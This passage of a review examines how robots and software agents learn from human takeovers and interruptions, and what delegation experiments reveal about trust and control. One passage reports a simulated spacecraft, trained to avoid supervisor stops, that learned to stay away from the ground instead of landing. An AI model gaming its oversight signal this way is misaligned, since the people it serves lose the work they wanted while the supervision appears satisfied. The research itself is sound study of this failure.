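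All five agents gave the same facts, so differences in their knowledge are unlikely to explain the result. Mehrotra and colleagues designed the agents to range from most to least similar to each participant, but participants rated the second agent as more similar than the first. The result is therefore a correlation between two ratings that the same person gave at about the same time, and someone who liked an agent may have rated it highly on both. An experimenter could separate the influence of values from that of perceived competence by telling participants an agent's priorities and accuracy, then changing one while keeping the other fixed.

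## Robots that learn a task from takeovers

Robots that learn a task from takeovers usually have only the log, whereas the adviser in the search mission could also use trust ratings. Their designers care more about improving the robot's policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) than about trust. The simplest methods treat every takeover as a sign that the robot was doing something wrong.

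### Copying the operator

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) taught a car to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The car drove itself until a human expert judged that it had entered an unsafe state. The expert then steered it back to safety and returned control. Only the expert's actions during these takeovers became new training data for the car to imitate. In a test with a real car and simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. A policy trained only on ordinary demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times, although Kelly and colleagues caution that the test was small.

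Engineers still train robots on operators' takeovers. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a version of this method in which many robots share one policy. The policy learns only from what operators did during takeovers, excluding the moments around the switch in control, when people may hesitate or jerk the controls.

What HG-DAgger learns from a nervous operator depends on what the operator does after taking over. If the owner of the table-clearing arm takes over out of fear and puts the glass on the tray, the arm learns to do the same, which is what the owner wanted. But if the owner pulls the arm back and leaves the glass where it is, the arm learns to leave it there. Similarly, a driver who brakes for obstacles that the car would have passed safely teaches the car to brake for them.

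HG-DAgger also learns a safety threshold from takeovers. Kelly and colleagues measure the car's uncertainty, which they call "doubt", by how much the several neural networks in its policy disagree. The threshold is the average doubt at the most recent quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the car collided 12 times as often when it started above this threshold as when it started below it. A nervous operator would take over while the car's doubt was still low, which would lower the threshold and make safe situations count as dangerous. The car's doubt is separate from the operator's b, which HG-DAgger doesn't estimate.

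### Avoiding takeovers

In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the robot learns from the operator's decision to take over instead of the action that follows. It receives a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. By trial and error, it learns to maximize its reward, which means being taken over as rarely as possible. The idea is that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. When a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the takeover suggests that the car should have avoided that situation, even though the braking doesn't show the car how to drive.

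With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with a 100% success rate in about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

A nervous operator would cause more trouble here than in HG-DAgger. Operators A and B both take over 73% of the time when the arm reaches for the glass. The arm's average reward is −0.73 for reaching and 0 for leaving the glass alone, so it learns from either operator to leave the glass alone. That suits B, who disliked the action. But A wanted the glass cleared, and once the arm stops reaching for it, A can no longer find out whether the arm would have succeeded.

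Luo and colleagues assume that people are more likely to take over when the robot acts badly. To see how much this assumption matters, they simulated two kinds of operator. One compared the robot's action with their own and took over 95% of the time when their own was better by a set margin, and 5% of the time otherwise. The other took over at random. The table gives the trained robots' average scores, where 100 is a reference expert's score.

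| Simulated task | Operator who judges actions | Random operator |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 |
| Walking on two legs | 104 | 67 |
| Hopping | 109 | 91 |

The random operator is a poor model of a nervous one, because random takeovers don't target any particular action. A nervous operator takes over mostly from actions that look risky, so more practice would make the robot more certain that those actions are bad. Another simulation by Luo and colleagues comes closer to this case. When they made the operators' judgement of the robot's actions less accurate, the robot learned a worse policy.

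A robot that learns to avoid takeovers may not learn its task, even when every takeover is justified. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. Trained with RLIF to avoid these stops, the spacecraft learned to stay away from the ground instead of landing. If the supervisor stopped every departure from the best action, only one policy would avoid takeovers, but when the supervisor stops only obvious mistakes, many policies avoid takeovers, including useless ones.

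Pronovost and colleagues' own method, RIFT, also keeps the new policy close to the robot's previous one, so a spacecraft that was already trying to land keeps trying. This would help less with operator A. Staying close to the old policy would slow the change, but the arm would still learn to stop reaching for the glass if the takeovers were weighted heavily enough.

The absence of a takeover can be misleading too. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. For half of them, the arm headed for the right hole in 75% of trials, and for the other half in only 25%. People let more mistakes pass with the poor robot and made more unnecessary corrections with the good one. The researchers had expected the opposite because everyone had the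 same goal. They thought people would distrust the poor robot and correct it unnecessarily, and would trust the good robot and miss some of its mistakes.

One possible reason is that people may have grown tired of pushing the arm, which would lower r_T. The poor robot needed correcting in 48 of its 64 trials and the good one in only 16. The participants also believed that the robot was learning from them, and some may have waited to see whether it had improved. RLIF would give each mistake they didn't correct the same reward as a correct action.

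### How MILE models a takeover

Korkmaz and Bıyık try to model why the operator took over. In their method, MILE, the operator decides without seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what the operator would do and on what they expect the robot to do. MILE represents each as a policy. The operator's own policy, π_h(a|s), is the probability that they would choose action a in state s. Their mental model of the robot, π̂(a|s), is the probability they assign to the robot choosing that action.

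Let Q(s,a) be the long-run value of action a in state s. The operator tends to choose actions with higher values:

π_h(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′))

where the sum runs over every available action a′. An operator who would choose action a compares its value with the average value of what they expect from the robot. They take over with probability

Φ( Q(s,a) − Σ π̂(a′|s)·Q(s,a′) − c )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which MILE uses in place of the logistic function. The threshold c is the constant, described earlier, that represents the effort of taking over. To get the overall takeover probability, MILE averages over the actions that the operator might choose:

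P(takeover|s) = Σ π_h(a|s)·Φ( Q(s,a) − Σ π̂(a′|s)·Q(s,a′) − c )

The robot does not know Q, but it can do without it. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives

ln π_h(a|s) − ln π_h(a′|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

because the denominator is the same for both actions. If an operator is nine times as likely to choose one action as another, for example, its value must be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. MILE can therefore replace the values with log-probabilities:

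P(takeover|s) = Σ π_h(a|s)·Φ( ln π_h(a|s) − Σ π̂(a′|s)·ln π_h(a′|s) − c )

Apart from c, this contains only the two policies. MILE uses one neural network for each and trains them together by minimising

J = λ·J₁ + (1−λ)·J₂

J₁ measures how badly the model predicts whether the operator takes over, including at moments when they do not. J₂ is high when the policy gives a low probability to the operator's actions during takeovers. Korkmaz and Bıyık set λ to 0.5. J₁ trains both networks, while J₂ trains only the policy. After training, the robot acts on the policy and no longer needs the mental model.

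### What the takeovers determine

MILE uses what the operator did after taking over, as well as the takeover rate. An owner who wants the glass left alone will probably move the arm away from it, while a nervous owner who wants it cleared may carry the glass to the tray. The policy learns through J₂ to leave the glass in the first case and to clear it in the second. MILE can explain the second takeover by a mental model in which the arm was about to do something clumsy.

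The decision to take over cannot separate the policy from the mental model by itself. Suppose there are two actions, one better than the other. Let p be the probability that the operator's policy gives to the better action, and e the probability that they expect the robot to choose the worse one. For an operator who would choose the better action, the term inside Φ becomes

e·ln(p/(1−p)) − c

The expected chance of an error, e, is multiplied by the strength of the preference, much as trust was multiplied by stakes in the earlier proof. If p is 0.8 and e is 0.9, the product is 0.9 × 1.39, or 1.25. If p is 0.9 and e is 0.57, the product is 0.57 × 2.20, also 1.25. With c = 1, both operators take over about 60% of the time. The first has a milder preference but expects the robot to get it wrong nearly every time, while the second has a stronger preference but thinks an error only slightly more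 likely than not. If we also count the occasions when each operator would choose the worse action, the second operator's e has to be about 0.52 instead of 0.57 for the rates to match, but the trade-off remains.

The operator's actions during takeovers can settle this by revealing p. However, J₂ treats these actions as a fair sample of what the operator would choose, while under MILE's own takeover rule, operators are more likely to take over when they have the better action in mind. The first operator above would choose the better action 80% of the time, but it accounts for about 95% of their actions during takeovers. A policy trained on these actions would put p at 0.95. To match the operator's overall takeover rate of about 50%, the mental model would then have to put e at 0.37 instead of 0.9. An operator who strongly distrusted the robot would appear to have firm preferences and moderate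 distrust. The bias is small for operators who nearly always choose the better action.

Even if p is right, different pairs of e and c can give the same takeover probability. For the first operator, lowering c from 1 to 0.5 and e from 0.9 to 0.54 leaves it unchanged. Any c from 0 to about 1.14 fits, with a matching e between 0.18 and 1. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand, at values from 3 for a lunar landing game to 150 for a robot arm that presses a button. In the simulations, they adjusted c to keep takeovers below 30%. They also set the spread of the normal distribution by hand, because the scale of log-probabilities varies widely between tasks. These choices are reasonable for training a robot, but a c chosen this way does not measure effort, so we cannot treat e as a measure of distrust.

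Learning c from the data does not solve the problem. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, learn c in an adapted version of MILE, which has one value function for the operator's preferences and another for the mental model. Adding 5 to every value in the second function and subtracting 5 from c leaves every prediction unchanged, so c cannot be identified from any number of takeovers. Wang and Fitzgerald had 876 corrections from 120 people but no direct record of what those people valued, so they tested how well the models inferred people's goals and predicted their corrections. A model could do well on both tests without separating values from expectations.

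With more than two actions, even knowing p and c would not reveal the operator's whole mental model, because the formula uses only the average value the operator expects. Suppose a firm grip is worth 0, a clumsy one −2 and dropping the glass −10. An operator who is certain of a clumsy grip expects −2, and so does one who thinks a firm grip is 80% likely and a drop 20% likely.

MILE also gives each action the same value whoever performs it. This works if the actions are small motor commands, because an owner who fears that the arm will drop a glass can then be modelled as expecting bad commands. But if the action is "clear the glass", a nervous owner who takes over and clears it has replaced the arm's action with the same action. The owner doubted whether the arm could carry out the action, which is what b measures and MILE does not represent. Unless c is very low, MILE can explain the takeover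 only on the assumption that the owner expected the arm to do something else.

### How well MILE works

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on four simulated tasks, using an expert program as the operator. After at most 15 practice episodes, MILE did at least as well as every alternative, including HG-DAgger and RLIF, on all four tasks. In a longer comparison on two of the tasks, it matched the expert's success rate within ten rounds of one episode each.

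But the simulated operators took over according to MILE's own formula. Korkmaz and Bıyık trained the operators' mental model to copy the robot's initial policy, using 100 of the robot's attempts, so none of these operators was unreasonably nervous. The simulations show that MILE learns quickly when its assumptions hold, but they do not test whether it separates belief from preference. To test that, researchers could simulate operators who expect far more errors than the robot makes, and check whether MILE recovers those expectations.

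The next test used a real robot arm, which had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole in a box. With one person supervising, MILE reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts each, while the other methods barely improved.

Ten people then supervised the same task, with takeover rates of around 30% to 40%. MILE predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network did, and better than a rule that always predicted no takeover, which would be right about 60% to 70% of the time. This suggests that MILE captures something about when real people step in. But the participants rated the robot's performance and their satisfaction, not how likely they thought the robot was to make a mistake, so the learned mental model could not be compared with their actual beliefs.

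Korkmaz and Bıyık started the mental model from the three robot attempts that participants had watched beforehand. These attempts are useful evidence from outside the takeover log, but using them this way assumes that participants formed accurate expectations from what they saw. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this limitation.

### When people actually take over

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when real people take over. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. To judge the arm's actions, the researchers trained a separate program to estimate how close the arm was to succeeding at each moment.

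The arm's actions at the moments of takeover were about as good as at other times, but its recent progress had usually stalled or reversed. The best-fitting rule predicted a takeover if the arm's estimated prospects had fallen by more than 0.158 over the previous nine steps, on a scale where immediate success is worth 1. The table compares this rule with two others on takeovers that the researchers had set aside for testing.

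| Rule for predicting a takeover | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Poor recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Poor current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Progress is the best predictor of the three, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. The pattern may also partly reflect what participants learned about the procedure before they started. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe them as stepping in when they judged the arm unsuccessful or too slow to make progress. Instructions can greatly affect when people take over. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives its operators written instructions to take over completely for the first three to five episodes and later to leave the robot alone after a severe mistake. Because the operators are following instructions,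 a takeover in the first episode would not be evidence of distrust or dislike.

If people do respond to stalled progress, MILE leaves out an important factor, which is how long the stall has lasted. It predicts takeovers from the current state, plus the previous three steps in the simulated arm tasks. An arm hovering over a glass stays in almost the same state, so MILE gives nearly the same takeover probability early and late in the stall. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people watch how a situation develops before they step in.

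An operator may take over from a stalled arm out of either distrust or dislike. The earlier operator values success at 4, failure at −6 and taking over at 0, and so needs a b of at least 0.6 to let the arm continue. Suppose b starts at 0.9, and the operator believes that the arm stalls for this long in 10% of successful attempts and 80% of failed ones. By Bayes' rule, b falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.08), or about 0.53, and the operator takes over out of distrust. Another operator might remain 90% sure of success but take over out of dislike, because they are in a hurry and value such a slow success less than doing the job themselves. In that case, a faster arm would help. The log would contain the same stall and takeover in both cases, unless someone also asked the operators for their reasons, as researchers have done with people who interrupt software agents.

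The corrections were often poor. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the arm's in only 52% to 70% of cases, and 30% of the takeovers left the arm further from its goal. This is a problem for HG-DAgger, which copies these actions, and for MILE, which uses them to learn what the operator wants. Some participants may have struggled with the controls. Others may have preferred a different approach. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that a task can have several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. An operator who prefers the left might take over out of dislike, even if the arm's grasp from the right was certain to work.

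Teegavarapu and colleagues' method therefore treats corrections as suggestions. The robot gets a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for actions similar to those people took during takeovers. The bonus shrinks as takeovers become rarer. On a real two-armed robot, this method put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts, while the strongest competing method never succeeded.

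A nervous operator should do less damage here than in RLIF because takeovers no longer define the goal, although the bonus would continue if the operator never relaxed. But the designer has to specify the goal in advance, which RLIF and MILE try to avoid. If the operator took over because they objected to the task itself, the robot would probably still learn to complete it, since completing it earns the reward.

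## Experiments that tell people how competent the agent is

An experimenter can try to set b, rather than infer it from takeovers, by telling people how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the experimenter announces that the table-clearing arm moves 80% of wine glasses safely, hoping that this stated success rate will replace the operator's own estimate. Operator A, who had given the arm an even chance of success, now values leaving it alone at 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.8, so A's takeover rate falls from 73% to 31%. Operator B already thought the arm would succeed 80% of the time, so B's takeover rate stays at 73%.

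Most experiments on this idea ask people whether to delegate a decision. Refusing to delegate is a variant of takeover in which the person keeps control from the start. Its advantage has the same form as it did for the plant operators:

(s − b)·(r_S − r_F) + m

where s is self-confidence and m covers the other attractions and costs of acting for oneself. If someone accepts that the agent is better than they are, the first part is negative. If they still keep control, and do so too often for chance mistakes to explain, m must be positive. In that case, distrust of the agent's competence is not the whole story.

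### Delegating to a person or to an AI

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants' earnings depended on their decisions. Each participant could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that people's reluctance to use algorithms may have less to do with distrust of AI than with a general preference for making their own decisions.

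The comparison with a human agent makes it unlikely that a special distrust of AI explains the reluctance to delegate. It is weaker evidence for a preference for autonomy. The paper's abstract doesn't report delegation rates, sample sizes, or any check that participants believed what they learned about the agents. Choice noise could also explain the reluctance, because when delegating is always the better choice, every careless error counts as underuse. Even with no liking for control, Operator A would still take over 31% of the time after hearing the announcement.

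A general preference for autonomy also does not explain why participants favoured the AI, since they give up the decision to either agent. They may have thought the AI more competent, or they may mind being let down by a person more than by a machine, a possibility discussed later. The preference for the AI does not seem to be limited to hiring and forecasting. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, Hüholt and Szech (2026, *Trusting machines with morality*) found more demand for delegating a moral decision to an AI than to a human.

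Surveys can give the opposite impression. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) presented representative samples in six countries with ten scenarios, most involving serious risks. Some respondents read about the human decision-maker's expertise, some about the data behind the algorithm, some about both and some about neither. A strong majority in every country preferred the human. But respondents were choosing whether a human or an algorithm should decide in a described situation, and could not choose to decide themselves. A description of someone's expertise also leaves readers to estimate how often that person is right, so it shifts b without setting its value.

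### Whether people believe the information

Disbelief could produce much the same behaviour as a liking for control. If operator A hears "80%" but raises their estimate only halfway towards it, from 0.5 to 0.65, A's takeover rate falls to 52% instead of 31%. An analyst who assumes that A accepted the announcement would infer that A values doing the job personally at about 0.9, when A actually places no value on it.

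People seem to change their minds about AI systems slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The AI had a fixed accuracy in each task. As participants saw how it performed, they updated their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule prescribes. Their decisions to accept the AI's output followed these beliefs more closely than its actual performance.

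Participants also carried beliefs from one task into the next. A participant whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Someone told that a forecasting agent is excellent may similarly discount the claim because another program once gave them poor advice. This is only indirect evidence about announcements, because Biswas and colleagues let people learn from results. A stated success rate might persuade people faster, or they might trust it less than results they have seen.

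Participants may also believe the information about the agent but think they would do better themselves. If an agent outperforms the average participant, a participant who thinks they are well above average may have no reason to delegate. If they are overconfident, their mistake is about s, and neither b nor m needs to be unusual.

Varying the payment for giving up control does not rule out these explanations. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf paid participants different amounts to give up control to an algorithm, with and without information about its performance. The information made people more willing to rely on the algorithm under some payments.

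Suppose someone expects to succeed 60% of the time alone, and success is worth €10 more to them than failure. If they believe an agent succeeds 80% of the time, they should pay up to €2 to delegate. If they will pay only €1, they may value control at €1. But they would also pay only €1 if they had no interest in control and believed the agent succeeded 70% of the time. Experimenters could help separate these explanations by asking people for their own estimates after announcing the agent's success rate, and by announcing several different rates to see whether their choices change with the rate.

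### The price of keeping control

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) asked participants to bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Participants also estimated each person's chance of answering correctly. Based on those estimates, betting on themselves would have maximized their expected earnings in 56.4% of decisions, but they bet on themselves in 64.9%. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

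*The Control Premium*, a 2012 working paper version by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, describes the experiment, which had 108 participants. In the three main conditions, participants looked at each question in both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated how likely they or their partner were to answer it correctly. They then made ten choices between two bets. Each bet paid $20, one if they answered a particular question correctly and the other if their partner correctly answered a different question. When choosing, they saw their earlier estimates but not the questions, so they had no new information that might change their estimates. They took the quiz afterwards.

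This design supplies most of the terms in the formula above. The two estimates are used for s and b, and the stakes are $20 whoever answers. Attitudes to risk don't matter, because both bets pay either $20 or nothing, so even a cautious person should choose the more likely one. The only term left to find is m. If someone bets on themselves until their own chance is more than 10 points below their partner's, they value control at 0.10 × $20, or $2.

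The working paper analyses the individual choices of 84 participants, 69 of whom chose consistently with a fixed cutoff of this kind. Owens and colleagues estimated the cutoffs in two ways. Taking the midpoint of the range that each person's choices allowed gave an average premium of $1.19. A more cautious method, which assumed a premium of zero unless the person had at some point chosen the bet they thought less likely to pay, gave an average of $0.62.

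Under the cautious rule, 45 of the 69 people placed no premium on control and 6 would pay to avoid it. The other 18 valued control at about $3 on average. A minority of people may therefore like control quite strongly and most not at all, although many of the 45 leaned slightly towards it. Of the 26 among them who faced an exact tie, 19 always bet on themselves.

Choice noise is a less plausible explanation here than in the delegation experiments. In the main conditions, participants' stated beliefs favoured betting on themselves 56.3% of the time. Random mistakes would have pulled the actual rate down towards 50%, but it was 59.9%.

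The published figure of 64.9% is larger, and it matches the working paper's rate for a separate group of 22 people, who saw the questions when they chose and never estimated any probabilities. The published gap may therefore be between some participants' beliefs and other participants' choices. Owens and colleagues argue that people hide their preference for control when their own estimates are on the screen, which would make the smaller gap an underestimate. But the 22 may also have been more confident than the people whose beliefs the researchers measured.

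The premium is small compared with many differences in competence. An average of $0.62 to $1.19 corresponds to about 3 to 6 percentage points of success, and participants almost always followed their beliefs when the two estimates differed by more than 20 points. An operator who kept control after being told that the agent was 30 points better would have to have a much stronger preference than most of these participants, or not fully believe what they were told. The premium might be larger for someone driving their own car than for a student answering a quiz question. Betting on a partner also leaves out much of what people may dislike about an agent, because the partner takes their own quiz and does nothing on the participant's behalf.

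### Telling participants about the partner

People usually know more about their own abilities than about someone else's, so they may bet on themselves to avoid the unknown. To test this, Owens and colleagues, in their working paper, varied what participants learned about their partner before estimating the partner's chances. The table shows two measures of the control premium. The first is the percentage of bets participants placed on themselves minus the percentage that their beliefs implied. The second is the average gap in success probability that participants accepted to keep control, calculated using the midpoint rule.

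| What participants knew | Extra bets on themselves | Average gap accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's question | 4.4 points | 4.1 points |
| Also the partner's own estimate | 5.8 points | 6.9 points |
| Also the partner's score on an earlier quiz, and how often others had answered the question correctly | 0.4 points | 7.7 points |

The two measures give different results when participants have the most information. Owens and colleagues rely mainly on the second and conclude that the control premium is separate from a dislike of the unknown. They attribute the 0.4 to a few participants who repeatedly bet on their partner even though they thought that bet was less likely to pay.

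But the second measure includes only people with a consistent cutoff, so it leaves out one participant in the last condition who bet against their own estimates six times in this way. Each condition had 26 to 33 people, so a few such participants can change the result. Good information about someone else's competence may therefore remove much of the average premium, which matters most for stated success rates.

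### Beliefs that include a liking for control

Stated beliefs can reflect a wish for control. Owens and colleagues asked participants to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly, then drew a random probability. If the estimate was higher than this number, participants won $20 if they answered correctly. Otherwise, they entered a lottery that paid $20 with the random probability. Someone who cares only about money does best by reporting their true belief, but someone who would rather depend on their own answer than on a lottery can overstate their chances to make the lottery less likely.

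Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, found that these concerns about control led people questioned by this kind of method to report beliefs about themselves 18% above their true ones. At least 68% of what researchers would usually call overconfidence was deliberate overreporting.

Participants who overreport their own chances can hide the preference the experiment is meant to measure. Suppose a participant thinks they have a 50% chance of success and their partner has a 55% chance, but bets on themselves anyway, giving up $1 of expected earnings for control. If they report 59% instead of 50%, researchers will think they just chose the better bet. Takeover studies that ask operators how well they would do the task themselves could have the same problem, because an operator who likes being in charge would look like one with high self-confidence.

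### When quality becomes easier to judge

An experiment can also weaken the influence of beliefs about an agent's general ability by letting people judge its work directly. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, uses a model from research on gender discrimination to describe this. An evaluator knows whether a human or an algorithm produced a piece of work, and sees an imperfect signal of its quality. The evaluator combines the signal with what they expected from that source. In Antoniou's model, the human's advantage in the evaluation is

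[τ_q / (τ_q + τ_η)]·(μ_H − μ_A) + (c_A − c_H)

The first part describes the evaluator's beliefs, where μ_H and μ_A are the average abilities the evaluator expects from humans and algorithms, τ_q measures how firm these expectations are, and τ_η measures how precise the signal is. The second part describes the evaluator's tastes, where c_A and c_H are the discomfort of approving work by an algorithm and by a human.

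Suppose the evaluator expects humans to be better by 2 and has an additional distaste of 0.5 for algorithms. If the signal of quality is as precise as the evaluator's expectations, the human's advantage is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the signal is nine times as precise, the advantage falls to 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and with a perfect signal only the 0.5 remains. Any aversion that remains once quality is clear therefore comes from taste, and the rest from belief.

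Antoniou tested this with 349 participants in the United Kingdom. Each judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct, and earned £0.50 for every accurate judgement. Some participants had questions with clear mathematical answers, which Antoniou expected to be easier to judge, and the others had questions about policy. Participants were told that the answers came from economists or from AI chatbots, or were told nothing about the source. The answers were the same whatever participants were told about the source.

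The source made no significant difference. Each participant's score was their number of "correct" verdicts minus their number of "incorrect" ones. Scores were 0.26 higher for economists on the policy questions and 0.12 lower on the mathematical ones. Changing one verdict moves the score by 2, so the larger difference amounts to about one verdict for every eight participants. Because there was no clear aversion to algorithms, Antoniou could not test whether such an aversion came from belief or taste. The experiment may have missed a modest aversion, since Antoniou calculated that it had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect.

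The mathematical questions may not have made quality clearer either. Participants who judged the policy questions got about 1.2 more verdicts right out of five than those who judged the mathematical ones. If the supposedly objective mathematical questions were harder to judge, they may have made the signal of quality less precise instead of more precise.

The task also gave participants little reason to act on a dislike of chatbots, because marking a chatbot's correct answer as wrong cost them money and did not reduce the chatbot's control over anything. Antoniou suggests that aversion may matter more when people delegate decisions and might regret the result. So the experiment suggests that people can judge an algorithm's work fairly, but it doesn't show that they would let the algorithm work unsupervised.

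### Beliefs about an agent in training

People's beliefs about an agent's competence can also change what the agent learns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called labellers compare pairs of an agent's attempts, and the agent learns to act more like the ones they prefer. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that labellers also consider what the agent could do after training. Their paper concerns beliefs about the agent's ability, whereas Shaheen and colleagues changed beliefs about the ground that a character walked on.

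In the paper's model, the probability that a labeller prefers the first of two clips is

1 / (1 + exp(−α·[A₁ − A₂]))

where α plays the role of k. A₁ and A₂ measure how good the actions in each clip are, assuming that the agent then continues as the labeller expects. Standard models use the same kind of formula but count only the rewards within the clip, or assume that the agent will act perfectly afterwards.

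Dandekar and colleagues describe a choice between a safe move that leads to 0 and a risky move that leads to a fork, where the agent will either gain 10 or lose 10. If the labeller thinks the agent will choose correctly with probability b, the risky move is worth 20b − 10, and they should prefer it only if b is above 0.5. This is the decision rule with r_S = 10, r_F = −10 and the safe move in place of the takeover, so comparisons have the same ambiguity between trust and preference.

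The paper also limits how much harm a mistaken belief can do. Suppose the labeller misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, compared with the belief that would lead to the best possible training result. Then

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ/(1−γ)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. An error of 1 with γ = 0.9 can cost at most 10. The proof assumes that labellers compare single actions without any choice noise, that the agent learns a separate rule for every state, and that it obeys every stated preference. It gives a worst case under these conditions and does not estimate the typical loss.

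Training sometimes works better when the labeller's belief about the agent's competence is inaccurate. Dandekar and colleagues simulated agents crossing a grid beside cliffs, and some of the agents moved at random part of the time. An agent that moved at random 10% of the time scored 3.1 on average when its simulated labeller assumed it never did, but only 1.5 when the labeller knew the true rate. The accurate belief worked best for the clumsiest agent, which moved at random half the time. With that belief it averaged −7.4, compared with −8.5 when the labeller assumed it never moved at random.

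### What labellers preferred after seeing a crash

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real labellers behave this way by asking 259 people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in every clip, but in one clip of each pair it drove faster, in a way that would be dangerous if done badly, and in the other it drove more slowly and safely.

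After attention checks and some random removals to balance the groups, each group had 46 people. Those who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small: in a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash was more cautious was 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

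Belief is a natural explanation, because the participants who saw the crash also wrote less favourable comments about the car's abilities. But watching a crash could also make people dread crashes more, which would lower r_F along with b. Giving participants the car's accident rate in a sentence might avoid some of that dread, although they might not believe it. The analysis also used only answers given with extremely high confidence, so some of the difference could come from the videos changing which questions people felt sure about.

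Nobody had to take the wheel in these comparisons, so the effort of taking over, confidence in one's own driving and the enjoyment of control did not directly affect the choice. This makes the comparisons simpler to interpret than takeovers, but it also means we cannot use them to predict how often the same people would take over from the car. If they did take over after seeing it crash, r_T would also matter, and a vivid memory of the crash might affect their confidence in their own driving.

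## People who supervise software agents

Users of software agents can do more than take over. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks before changing a file or running a command, and the user approves or refuses. Users can also tell it to stop asking about some or all actions, and they can interrupt it while it works. Some agents that operate a web browser let the user take over for a few clicks and then hand control back.

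Refusals and interruptions are variants of takeover in which the user stops the agent but does not necessarily do the job themselves. The table shows what each signal mostly concerns and how an analyst could misread it.

| Signal | What it mostly concerns | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving one action | That action | The user did not read the request |
| Refusing one action | That action | The user doubts the agent in general |
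| Granting standing permission | Future actions of that kind | The user is tired of requests |
| Interrupting | What the agent is doing now | The user is in a hurry or has changed their mind |
| Taking over | The next step or steps | The user enjoys the work or does it faster |
| Handing control back | The remaining steps | The user is tired of the work |

The operators in MILE's model have to guess what the agent will do next, while someone who refuses a command can see it written out. But they may still refuse out of either distrust or dislike. A user might refuse a command that deletes old files because they suspect it would delete the wrong ones, or because they want to keep the files.

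Standing permission is better evidence of general trust, because it covers commands the user has not seen yet. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that many users set up very broad permissions for convenience.

### Experienced users of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

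If experience changed only trust, these two trends should not occur together, because a user with a higher b should grant permission more readily and interrupt less. With stakes of 10 and k = 1, for example, raising b by 0.1 would cut the interruption rate from 5% to about 2%. Trust alone could explain the rise to 9% only if b fell by about 0.06, but then auto-approval should have become rarer. Something besides trust must therefore change with experience, although trust may well rise too.

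Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance and can refuse it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this account, interruptions replace refusals, and a user can interrupt more often while objecting to the same actions as before.

If experience only moved people from manual approval to auto-approval, and sessions of both kinds had equally many turns, users would have to interrupt in 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under auto-approval to produce the observed rates. The average would be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% for new users and 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9% for experienced ones.

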